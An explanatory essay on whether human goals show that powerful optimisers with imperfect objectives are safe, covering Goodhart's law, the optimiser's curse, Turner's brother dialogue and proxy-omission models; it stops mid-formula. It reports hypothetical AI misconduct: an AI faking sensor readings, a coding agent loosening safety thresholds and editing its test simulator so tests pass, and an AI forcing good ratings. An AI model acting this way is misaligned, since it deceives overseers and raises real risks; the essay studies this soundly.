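# Human goals as an analogy for whether powerful optimisers are safe or dangerous

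## What is being compared, and the two conclusions drawn

People pursue goals that nobody has specified exactly. A parent wants the children to do well and a mayor wants the town to prosper, but neither could write down precisely what that means. Most people cause no disaster, even by the standards their goals were meant to serve. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about what this shows. According to a well-known argument in the field, a sufficiently powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal would ruin nearly everything of value. Some writers think the human case refutes this argument. Others reply that people are harmless only because they are weak at searching for ways to achieve their goals, have little power and live among others who keep them in check.

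In this dispute, an optimiser is anything that chooses among options by how well they score on some goal, such as a shopper, a government or a chess program. Both sides want to know what happens when the goal is slightly wrong and the optimiser becomes more powerful. Much of the vocabulary comes from economics and statistics, where the problem predates concerns about AI.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

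A proxy is a measure or goal that stands in for what someone really wants but differs from it in some way. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples, such as test scores for education, GDP for welfare and step counts for health. Someone who walks more because they wear a step counter will probably become healthier. But if the count becomes the target, they may walk on an injured knee to reach the daily figure, or give up swimming because the counter doesn't record it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it.

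*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. In the regressional kind, picking the person with the highest step count partly means picking someone whose wristband overcounts, and this problem affects any inexact measure. The extremal kind occurs far from ordinary conditions, since forty thousand steps a day may not improve health even if eight thousand do. The causal kind comes from acting on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, as when the wearer sits on the sofa and shakes one arm. In the adversarial kind, other people respond to the measure to serve their own aims, as when an employer pays a bonus for steps and staff attach their wristbands to their dogs.

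How much harm follows is a separate matter, as a small example from Neth shows. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, that they matter equally, and that limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, with neither quantity able to fall below zero. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness will push x to about 4.25 and let beauty drop to zero. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Whether the same defective goal does harm therefore depends on the starting point, and in both cases the damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero.

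So Goodhart's law alone does not produce catastrophic exploitation, in which an outcome scores well on the goal pursued but is nearly worthless by the standard the goal was meant to serve. A total of 4.25 out of a possible 6.64 is disappointing but far from worthless.

### The optimiser's curse

A second problem arises when the optimiser has to estimate how well each option would do, even if its goal leaves nothing out. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that have been overestimated. The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook calculation in which every option is worth 0 and the errors have a standard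 deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in overestimating how well the chosen option will turn out, so the result can disappoint even though the choice itself may be good. If all the estimates are equally noisy, picking the option with the highest estimate is still the best policy. This policy becomes a problem when some estimates are much noisier than others.

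A raffle devised by the alignment researcher Alex Turner illustrates this. The winner may take one prize. One is a book truly worth 10, and the others are widgets each truly worth 1. The winner's estimates of these values have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. The winner looks at every prize and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

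| Widgets on offer | Average score of the best-looking widget | Chance that a widget outscores the book | Average true worth of the prize taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | over 99% | 1.0 |

With ten widgets, the winner usually goes home with the book, but with a thousand, the winner almost always goes home with a widget after expecting something worth about 14. The estimates are unbiased and nobody tampers with the prizes. But more widgets mean more chances for a large overestimate, so the winner chooses a worse prize and is disappointed by it.

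The same pattern appears in choices between charities. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty charities of equal average quality, where the estimates for half had errors four times as large as the rest. One of these uncertain charities had the top estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the uncertain half saved nearly twice as many lives as one who considered all thirty.

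Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. The chooser begins with a prior, a view formed before the analysis of how good such options usually are and how much they vary, and pulls each estimate towards it. In the simple version that titotal works through, the corrected value is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

If true values have a spread of 100 lives and errors a spread of 50, α is 0.8. With a prior average of zero, an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. If the errors have a spread of 200, α is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50. In the simulation, shrinking estimates this way removed the bias and led to better choices.

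It did so because the simulated donor knew both spreads. In the raffle, if the winner believes that prizes are worth 5 on average, with a spread of 2, the formula shrinks the widget's score from 14 to 6.8 and the book's from 10 to 9, so the winner rightly takes the book. If the winner instead believes the spread is 5, the scores shrink to 10.5 for the widget and 9.8 for the book, so the winner wrongly takes the widget. The winner applies the formula correctly both times, but whether they choose the right prize depends on their guess about how much prizes vary.

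Such guesses are hard to check because, as titotal points out, an evaluator sees only estimates, never the true values. The *AISC team report*, on softer forms of optimisation, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the region where designers have much data, so the prior matters most where there is least to base it on. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning, the method behind this correction, fully defeats even the regressional Goodhart effect.

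### Goodhart's Curse and strong optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, named the combination of these two problems Goodhart's Curse. If V is the true goal and U is the proxy, then U equals V plus the gap between them, so a search for the highest U favours both a high V and a large gap. Optimising U therefore selects for cases where it overrates V, and a wider search finds more of them. The part of the gap that comes from ignorance shrinks as the optimiser learns more, but the part that comes from a mistake in the definition of U does not. For example, if step count is the proxy for health, an optimiser that knows everyone's step count exactly still doesn't know how healthy they are.

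El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how often very large gaps occur between the proxy and the true goal (the tail of the gap's distribution). If such gaps are frequent enough, an extreme score is mostly error and pushing the proxy further can set back the true goal, but if they are rare enough, a very high score is still decent evidence of real value. The theorem does not establish which kind of gap separates a person's goals from what other people want, and much of the disagreement about the human case is in effect about that.

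Strong optimisation means choosing the highest-scoring option from a vast range, with the means to carry out almost any of them. It combines search and power, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. A chess program searches a huge number of options but can only move pieces, while a hereditary king may consider just three courses of action but have an army to carry out any of them. Neth makes a similar distinction for AI systems, arguing that heavy optimisation pressure makes a proxy more likely to fail, while deployment on a planetary scale makes a failure more harmful. The raffle involves search but hardly any power, since the worst possible outcome is a widget.

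The most pessimistic claim in this area, known as the fragility of value, is that optimising slightly wrong values very hard yields a nearly worthless world. The claim depends on both search and power being at full strength. Mild optimisation tries to avoid at least full-strength search by pursuing a goal while deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring option.

### The argument from people

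According to the analogy, people have imperfect goals but mostly avoid catastrophic exploitation, so imperfect goals need not be fatal. Any argument that they must be fatal once an agent is capable enough therefore contains a mistake.

Both premises are incomplete. Goals can only be "imperfect" relative to some standard, and the argument doesn't include one. If the standard is a person's own values, their goals are not a proxy at all, and there is nothing to explain. People use at least three other standards, which lead to quite different assessments of the same person.

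One standard of comparison is reproductive success. Natural selection shaped human desires through their effect on how many descendants people left, and people with those desires now use contraception, which is a large departure from that standard. Hardly anyone regards this as a misfortune, because natural selection has no wishes that a couple could disappoint by having only one child.

Another standard is the brain's reward, the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes it as a built-in function that counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that also includes various social drives. A learning process then shapes a person's motivations to match this function. The essay warns that if a machine built the same way matched its reward function too closely, it would come to exploit the function's errors,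 for instance by forcing people to give it good marks. If that is right, reward is itself a proxy, and some distance between an agent's goals and its reward is a protection.

The last standard is the wishes of other people. It comes closest to what worries people about AI, because in both cases one party acts and another lives with the result. Human goals are mixed by this standard, because most people care a lot about a few others, somewhat about many more, and also about themselves.

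A sound version of the argument has to measure human goals and their outcome against the same standard, but people can switch standards without noticing. For example, someone might cite reproductive success to show that human goals are badly imperfect, then cite how tolerably people treat their neighbours to show that no catastrophe followed. Together these observations prove nothing, because they use different standards.

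### The two conclusions

The hopeful conclusion is that a powerful optimiser can be safe with an imperfect objective. Its supporters point out that people are the one well-studied example of general intelligence, and that billions of them care about someone else without perfectly representing what that person wants. If the case for disaster implies that such care must lead to ruin as people grow more capable (Turner's test is a loving brother with unlimited power), supporters find that hard to believe. They also doubt that a capable agent would score a vast number of plans and take the top one, because this is a foreseeably bad way to decide, and an agent able to see that can decide differently.

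*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* states a modest version of the hope: if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. It also says that writing the code to give a machine good social motives is an unsolved problem. On this reading, the human case shows that a safe mind with imperfect goals is possible, but leaves open whether anybody knows how to build one.

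Those who draw the sceptical conclusion accept the observation but explain it differently. On their view, people consider few options, can carry out fewer, and answer to spouses, employers, courts and voters. In the raffle, for example, someone who had only watched draws with ten widgets would think the method works well, which is true of those draws but badly wrong for a draw with a thousand. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that social norms and institutions are what make it tolerably safe to delegate to human agents, and that they do not yet constrain AI systems in the same way. If these limits and checks explain good human conduct, that conduct is little evidence of how an agent no longer subject to them would behave.

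The two conclusions overlap more than the tone of the dispute suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith grants that even minor flaws are a problem in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, but argues that nobody needs to build such a system. He therefore accepts the sceptics' point about strong optimisation but denies that it settles what to expect of the machines people will actually make.

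### What to ask of a case

There are many examples of agents with imperfect goals, but most fit both conclusions equally well. For example, we can't test either conclusion by looking at a kind neighbour with a modest income and a busy week.

How much an example can show depends on four facts. The first is the standard by which the goal counts as imperfect, and whether the outcome is judged by the same standard. The second is how far the goal departs from that standard, since a goal that hardly departs from it does not test the theory. The third is how strong the optimisation is, with search and power assessed separately, because an agent can be weak in search, like a tyrant with few ideas, or in power, like an ingenious clerk with no authority. The fourth is who can correct the agent, and whether they could still do so if the agent resisted.

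The strongest example for the hopeful side would be an agent that had a clearly imperfect goal, searched a wide range of options, and had great power and nobody to stop it, yet still treated the people it affected well. The strongest example for the sceptics would be an agent whose conduct went from harmless to ruinous because its search widened or its power grew, while its goals stayed the same.

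## Would a brother with unlimited power still be good to you?

In August 2022, Alex Turner wrote a dialogue about whether he could trust his brother with unlimited power. Turner believed that his brother cared about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. He also believed that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner valued, even if the dictatorship were bad for other reasons. If both beliefs are true, something must be wrong with the argument that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would ruin nearly everything.

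Turner wrote both parts of the dialogue, his own and an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and he doesn't claim that the real Yudkowsky would endorse the lines. The real Yudkowsky might therefore have replies that the dialogue leaves out. When Turner published it, he called the presentation "somewhat confused" and said that he now had a better idea of where the problems arise.

### The three options

Since the brother would be a powerful agent with an imperfect grasp of what someone else values, Turner concludes that one of three things must be true:

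- his brother cares about him "perfectly" after all;
- his brother, as dictator, would create a future that is worthless by Turner's values;
- the argument is wrong.

Turner's brother seems unlikely to care about him perfectly if that requires a complete and accurate picture of what Turner wants, since most people have had a disappointing birthday present from somebody who loves them. A worthless future also seems unlikely, because it is hard to imagine that a loving brother who could give Turner anything would give him nothing he wants. Turner therefore thinks the argument is wrong.

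The example is better designed than most appeals to human kindness. Turner uses his own values to judge both the brother's goals and the resulting future, and he removes the laws and neighbours that normally keep people in check. But he chose somebody who loves him, so we can't learn from the example how the dictator would treat a stranger.

### Where the caring comes from and how it works

The dialogue starts with the roles reversed, so Turner becomes powerful instead of his brother. He imagines that nobody builds an advanced AI, that people live much longer, and that he slowly becomes very old and very clever. If Goodhart's Curse works as Yudkowsky described it, small errors in Turner's wish to help his brother should do more damage as his abilities grow, until his brother deeply regrets the result. Turner thinks this prediction is plainly false. When he imagines the choices he would face,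 he finds that he wouldn't do that to his brother.

The imagined Yudkowsky objects that it is no surprise that humans pursue human values, such as helping relatives. Turner answers that he wants his brother to have a good life by the brother's own values, which is what is supposed to be so hard to get an AI to want. Billions of people care about each other in this way every day.

The imagined Yudkowsky then appeals to kin selection, in which natural selection favours helping relatives because they share many of the same genes. He says that over many generations this built complicated machinery for caring into the brain, and that the caring feels simple only because people experience it from the inside. Turner replies that this explains where the caring came from but not how it works, just as saying that a good garage worked on a car doesn't explain what makes it fast. He adds that natural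 selection never made people want as many descendants as possible, so it would be odd if it had given them a flawless concern for their brothers that still works in the modern world. He finds it more likely that the concern is flawed and that the flaws matter less than the theory implies.

The origin of a brother's caring matters more than Turner allows. Natural selection shaped it among people who could share food with a brother or take his side in a fight, but could not redesign his mind. That origin gives us reason to expect a brother to be good to you when he has ordinary human power, but not when his power is unlimited.

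*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers the kind of mechanism that the dialogue lacks. According to this hypothesis, people already simulate what others want because they need to predict one another to get along. Love adds a drive that makes it rewarding to think of the other person getting what they want, or even just existing. If this is right, caring about someone's wishes is much simpler than a list of those wishes, and natural selection didn't have to build much to produce it. But the reward comes from a thought about the other person, so someone with a mistaken picture of his brother can enjoy that thought while the brother is unhappy.

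### Whether the brother would search widely enough to do harm

The imagined Yudkowsky's better reply is that people don't search powerfully enough to suffer the worst forms of Goodhart's Curse. Turner asks what "powerful enough search" means and why anyone should expect to meet an agent that does it. The imagined Yudkowsky sighs and says that humans think with a jumble of rules of thumb, whereas an AI's thinking will become more unified and efficient, and that people who have only ever been human fail to see the difference. Turner objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that calling humans a mess doesn't explain why their caring survives. The dialogue ends with Turner admitting that he doesn't know what Yudkowsky would say next.

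The raffle gives "powerful enough search" at least one clear meaning, because the winner's method goes from good to terrible as the number of widgets rises from ten to a thousand. Real agents may not choose that way, and Turner says he wouldn't. He would refuse any change to himself that he could foresee ending his concern for his brother. He would also refuse to rate "a trillion zillion" plans and take the top one, because he knows that plan could be worse than doing nothing.

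This is sensible, but it changes what the example can prove. The brother in Turner's example has unlimited power and great intelligence, but he doesn't use them for the kind of search that is dangerous according to the theory, so he isn't a counterexample to a claim about strong optimisers. He may still be a counterexample to the broader claim that any sufficiently capable agent with imperfect values leads to ruin. That depends on whether an agent can be extremely capable without searching in this way, which in turn depends on how its values steer its search.

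One reader of the dialogue described how a brother might decide better. Suppose he can either commit his sister now to whichever of ten futures looks best, or take a step that keeps all ten open. If he scores each option by the best future it leads to, the two options tie. But he will know more later, so keeping the choice open is better. If he has no idea yet which future she would like, choosing now gets her an average one. If he waits until he knows, the best of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. So even an agent that cares only about results has a reason not to fix the future based on its early estimates.

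The reader concluded that helping people almost entirely means giving them more power over their own future. Another reader objected that people sensibly restrict choices, as when parents fence off a staircase. The first replied that the fence protects the child's future choices, because a bad fall would take away more of them than the fence does. That is true, but the brother then has to judge which of his sister's choices carry a similar risk, and he can get that wrong.

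### Whether introspection can settle the matter

Turner's main evidence is introspection. A pseudonymous reader, Bunthut, argued in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies* that introspection can't establish what Turner wants it to. According to Bunthut, imagining the future shows Turner only that he would do what his brother wanted *if he noticed* that he was pursuing something else. But Turner's ability to notice this is also part of him, and it too relies on an imperfect measure of what his brother wants. If things went wrong in the way the theory describes, he wouldn't notice the difference.

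Suppose, for example, that one in ten of the plans a brother might consider would make his sister miserable but look better to him than any good plan, and that his conscience catches 99% of these. If he considers ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that he misses a harmful one and chooses it. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is nearly certain, even though his conscience is equally good in all three cases. The result depends heavily on how common such plans are. If only one in a million is harmful in this way, a brother who considers ten thousand plans has only about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing one.

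Turner replied that he was interested in the factual question of whether he would bring about good outcomes by his brother's values if he were very powerful and clever. He also suggested returning to the version where his brother has the power. Turner knows his own values directly and has a good idea of how his brother sees them. He still predicts that his brother would bring about good outcomes for him, and he could ask his brother to imagine the situation and report back.

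Reversing the roles helps, because Turner can draw on years of watching his brother as well as on his own imagination. But he has only ever seen his brother with ordinary powers. Bunthut granted that the prediction may be true but denied that introspection, or generalising from it to other people, is enough to know it. Bunthut recalled having definite beliefs at five about their adult self, some of which turned out to be wrong. Bunthut could not even say how well the adult's values match the child's, because the child was too confused to have a clear view.

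Growing from a child into an adult is presumably a much smaller change than going from an adult to a superintelligence. Turner admits in a footnote that he may have glossed over how hard it is for people to become more intelligent while keeping their values. His promise to refuse harmful changes covers only those he can foresee. If he went through a hundred improvements, and each had a 1% chance of damaging his concern for his brother in a way he couldn't detect, that concern would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

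### A medieval brother

Another reader argued that the kindness Turner finds in himself is a cultural achievement and doesn't simply come with being a brother. In this account, people took thousands of years to learn to care for each other well. They learned from the complaints of those who were cared for badly, which only worked because those people had enough power to insist. A Stone Age or medieval person suddenly given godlike power would not have learned these lessons, and would force some terrible idea of the good on everyone they loved. For example, a Stone Age person with this power who had known a lot of pain might put their whole family into a state of permanent pleasure without asking.

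The reader thought much the same would happen today. If we picked two people at random who love each other and made one a god, the other's life would probably become fairly miserable, and the god wouldn't listen to objections. Only a few people who have worked hard at being kind would do better, and the reader was willing to call their caring perfect. On this view, most brothers would fail Turner's test, and the rest wouldn't qualify for it because it requires imperfect values.

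A third participant argued that Stone Age people would probably do many nice things for their families, such as giving them plenty of resources. This participant thought people treat each other better now because more education and better food have made them cleverer. The philosophers of ancient Greece were also a counterexample to the story about forced pleasure, since they valued a flourishing life over pleasure alone. The critic partly conceded this but replied that many medieval people held religious and nationalist views that would be catastrophic if someone had the power to impose them everywhere.

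The medieval example is more convincing, because we know that people did terrible things for the good of others. A father who believed that heretics suffer forever in hell might terrorise his children into orthodoxy out of love. But his mistake is partly factual, and he might discover it if he became superintelligent before he acted. If he gained power without better understanding, he would act on the mistake, so the outcome depends heavily on which he gains first. Turner's dictator has both, which makes him an easier case than any real ruler. The critic replied that such a person would have to manage their own education, and might cling to their errors or recklessly alter their mind before learning better.

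The objection seriously weakens the claim that the world already contains billions of examples of safe caring. In most of those examples, the person being cared for can complain, leave or fight back, and the dictator's brother can do none of these.

### Caring that corrects itself

Bunthut also suggested that Turner may have dismissed perfect caring too quickly. A person who makes mistakes now can still care perfectly, in the sense that matters for the argument, if they would correct those mistakes as they became more intelligent and better informed. Bunthut added that caring about whatever a certain person values is fairly simple, so evolution could have produced it even if evolution may not have been able to build in that person's values one by one.

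Suppose a brother wants his sister to become a doctor because he thinks she would love the work, and she tells him she hates medicine. He will keep pushing if he mainly wants a doctor in the family, but he will stop if he wants her to have the life she wants, because medicine was only his best guess at what that life would be. In the second case, his error comes from ignorance and shrinks as he learns more.

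Yudkowsky anticipated this idea in his article on Goodhart's Curse, which Turner quotes. He agreed that an AI should obviously treat its goal as an estimate of what people really value and improve the estimate as it learns. But the designers might wrongly define what it means to treat the goal as an estimate, and strong optimisation would magnify that error too.

The same difficulty arises for the brother, who needs a way to find out what his sister wants. If he relies on what she says, she may be mistaken. If he relies on whether she is pleased afterwards, he could succeed by making her easier to please. One reader asked Turner what he would do if he became so clever that his brother could no longer understand his advice but still trusted it. The advice might be excellent, yet the brother would increasingly be living a life Turner had chosen. Caring can correct itself only if it includes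 a view about which of the other person's wishes count and how far the carer may influence them. Most loving people have such a view, but they have never had to apply it with the power to rewrite someone's mind.

If self-correcting care counts as perfect, Turner's example no longer refutes the argument, because the brother lacks the kind of imperfection the argument is about. This would still be good news for the hopeful side, because a designer would need only a machine that keeps trying to find out what people value and doesn't cheat, not a complete description of anyone's values. The example shows that such care may be possible, but not how to build it.

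### Choices that nobody has faced

Another objection, raised by a reader, is that the brother's values may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The reader argued that people can judge a new case by comparing it with old ones only if it is of the same kind. Otherwise they fall back on whatever assumptions and mental habits they have, so two brothers who agreed on every ordinary question might do very different things. The reader expected that even a tenfold increase in computing power would probably lead Turner to do something really bad to his brother.

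The reader didn't give an example, and another participant asked for one. Conitzer, in a chapter on how hard it would be to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, explains why good examples are hard to find. Such an AI would probably have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts fit badly, so we can't say what they are.

We can only illustrate unfamiliar options with ones that people have imagined but never had. Suppose the brother could remove his sister's grief for a dead friend, or make a thousand copies of her. We can't tell from his record of kindness whether he would consider the grief part of her, or what he would owe the copies. But a brother who is unsure can leave his sister as she is, so unfamiliar options are most dangerous when an agent feels confident about them or must always take the option with the highest score. The tenfold figure is a guess,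 and the reader had no more evidence for it than Turner had for the opposite view.

### A counterexample that nobody has observed

Turner attacks a universal claim, so one real exception would refute it. The brother would be an exception if he cared imperfectly in the relevant sense, optimised as strongly as the theory requires, and still produced a good future. But Turner makes the good future believable partly by having the brother refuse to search through an enormous number of plans, so the example does not refute the claim about strong optimisation. It is a much better challenge to the broader claim that any agent with imperfect values becomes disastrous once it is capable enough. People who make that claim need to explain what would go wrong with the brother.

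Even there, the challenge rests on an untested prediction. No human has ever become a superintelligent dictator, and those who predict that the brother would do terrible things are also relying on their imagination. Turner's prediction is still somewhat persuasive, because we know a lot about brothers, and a loving one doing some good is more plausible than him leaving nothing worth having. That is a reason to be less confident in the universal claim, but not enough to reject it. Someone can also doubt this argument without thinking that AI is safe. Turner later wrote an op-ed, as a former Google DeepMind employee, urging people to listen to the warnings about AI.

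Another reader thought the example was too easy for a different reason. Compared with the range of all possible minds, two humans are almost identical, so the brother's values may be close enough to Turner's that optimising them would do Turner very little harm. An AI's values might be much further from Turner's.

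## Two people with slightly different values, each deciding the whole future

The similarity between any two people would be reassuring if almost identical values always led to almost identical futures, but if value is fragile, they may not. Suppose two people have slightly different values, and each in turn gets to decide the whole future. Unlike Turner's brother, who refused to search through an enormous number of plans, these two consider every possible future and choose the one they rate highest. How good would the second person's choice be by the first person's values?

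### Leaving out boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would be happy with a future that doesn't look human, with strange beings whose pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such beings will exist only if something that values them brings them about.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third values everything people do except conscious experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he isn't sure that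 this is possible. He claims that several different omissions would each be ruinous, but not that every omission would be.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily share human boredom, because only a limited kind of boredom is useful. Someone new to a city who cares only about the quality of dinner will try restaurants for a while and then eat at the best one every night. People also want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of human evolution.

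### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples all remove a value completely, so they provide little evidence about an AI that has learned every human value slightly wrong, which seems the more likely result of training on a lot of human data. She says she can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. For example, it is hard to see why an AI that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would ruin the universe.

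A small calculation supports her. Suppose the best experience is worth 100 the first time, each repeat is worth 10% less than the one before, and something new is always available at 50. The mind will have the best experience seven times before moving on. If its boredom is half as strong, so that each repeat is worth 5% less, it will have the experience fourteen times, and it will repeat it for ever only if it never gets bored.

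But a mind can also be wrong about what counts as a repeat. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim describe aliens with much weaker boredom who replay one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. If they count the experience as new whenever a pixel changes, even strong boredom will never make them try something else. The size of an error therefore depends on whether it concerns how much a value matters or which things it applies to.

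Grace compares values to faces. A drawing without a nose doesn't look like a face, so faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense. Yet almost none of the computer-generated faces she looked at had anything obviously wrong with them, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. Children drawing from memory may forget the nose, and she thinks someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom in the same way. She thinks machines that learn from examples will make different and smaller mistakes.

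She also argues that human values span a range. If people would still disagree after thinking as long as they liked, then an AI with values inside the range of their disagreement would, on average, decide the future no worse than some other person would. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. Some error must therefore be tolerable, and the questions are then how much and whether training can keep an AI's values within that limit.

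This argument is only as comforting as the idea of a stranger deciding the future. Grace admits that the result could still be a huge loss compared with a future you chose yourself, but says that anyone who believes this has a problem that isn't specific to AI.

### When a small error stays small

Two researchers who replied to Grace agreed that some small errors are harmless, and the mathematics behind this is simple. Let V be the true value of each possible state of the world and U the proxy. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than e, in any state. Let a be the state with the highest true value and b the one with the highest proxy score. Then

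V(b) ≥ U(b) − e ≥ U(a) − e ≥ V(a) − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never off by more than e, and the middle one holds because b has the highest proxy score. So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2e. If values run from 0 to 100 and e is 2, the loss is at most 4. It would be exactly 4 if, for instance, a state worth 95 and a state worth 91 both had a proxy score of 93 and the optimiser picked the second. This limit holds however many states the optimiser considers, so strong search alone doesn't make a slightly wrong goal dangerous.

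But the error must be small in every state. Suppose there are a million states, and the proxy is exactly right about all but one, which is worthless but scores 101. The proxy's average error is about 0.0001, far smaller than in the previous example, yet an optimiser that considers every state will choose the worthless one.

The strength of the search now matters a lot, as it did for the brother whose conscience occasionally missed a harmful plan. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a designer who checks ten thousand random states still has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

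The researchers expect training to produce errors like this one. Their main example is an AI that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine. If the people who judge its work see only the readings, they will approve of a faked good outcome as readily as a real one. More training examples won't help, because people will make the same mistake when they mark them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar case. An electricity company gives a coding agent a goal based on the number of power cuts and regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. Its score is excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up.

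The researchers think most human disagreements are harmless, since nearly everyone would object to faked readings if they knew about them. That is plausible for faked readings, but the 2e limit applies to two people only if they roughly agree about every possible future, including ones neither has thought about.

They also think Grace's faces show less than she suggests. An image generator produces new examples that resemble the ones it learned from, whereas a discriminator scores how much an image looks like a face. If you search all possible images for the one with the highest score, the result isn't an especially good face, or even a face. A machine meant to do better than any human has no superhuman examples to copy, so its makers may have it search for high scores instead. Grace's evidence is therefore encouraging about machines that imitate people, but much less informative about machines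 that optimise a learned score.

### Goals that leave something out

Omissions like Yudkowsky's are the subject of a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about several features of the world, and a robot's goal mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- the person always prefers more of each feature;
- the features compete for limited resources, so that eventually the robot can raise one only by lowering another;
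- the robot's goal increases with every feature it mentions and ignores the rest;
- the robot keeps going until its score is as high as possible, or rises without limit.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the robot about only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four quantities can fall below zero.

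| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does good at first and then harm, even though its goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of its goal will be at the minimum. If one of these features were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little more of it.

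The damage is limited here because the omitted feature cannot fall below zero, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted feature can fall much further. If it can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's total below any given level. The theorem requires that moving too far in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. This is true, for example, if each further gain in a feature is worth less relative to what must be given up for it.

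Neth's example shows how this happens if we let beauty fall to −100. An optimiser that counts only happiness will lower beauty that far, because doing so frees enough resources to raise happiness by about 0.07. The total then falls from 4.25 to about −96. The optimiser will give up any amount of beauty for the slightest gain in happiness, even though it doesn't dislike beauty.

The result is very different if the goal includes beauty but undervalues it. An optimiser that gives beauty half its proper weight reaches a total of 6.47 out of a possible 6.64, and one that gives it a tenth still reaches 5.05. So the theorem supports both Yudkowsky's claim about missing values and Grace's point that a missing value is a special case.

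Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that certain changes make the robot useful, such as having it keep everything its goal doesn't mention exactly as it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided its goal correctly values the features it does mention. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Another approach is for the person to keep updating the goal, telling the robot at each stage to pursue the features where a little more of the limited resources would do the most good. On the website these are revenue and engagement at first, because both start low, but once all four features reach 5 the person should stop the robot. This guarantees improvement only if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react, doesn't interfere with the updates, and never sacrifices anything without using the resources this frees. If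 the robot might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

At each stage, the person gives the robot a goal that includes only the features that currently matter most and least. The robot gives up some of the least important feature to gain more of the most important one, and leaves everything else alone. Each trade guarantees some improvement, and together the trades lead to the best possible state.

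People already manage one another's imperfect goals in a similar way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts are nearly always incomplete, because writing down every possibility would be impossible or too expensive. The parties often leave gaps on purpose and expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them later with better information. A person who decides the whole future alone has no court to fill the gaps in their goal and nobody who can update it.

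### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result that covers more than omissions. They consider an AI that has a fixed goal about outcomes and knows how to achieve it. In their model, an AI that acts at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. A robot with an untrained brain falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal.

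They then work out how much information about people's real preferences a goal must contain to be safe. In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let q be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, s the chance of a safe result that the designer insists on, and p the chance that any particular outcome is achievable. The goal must then contain at least

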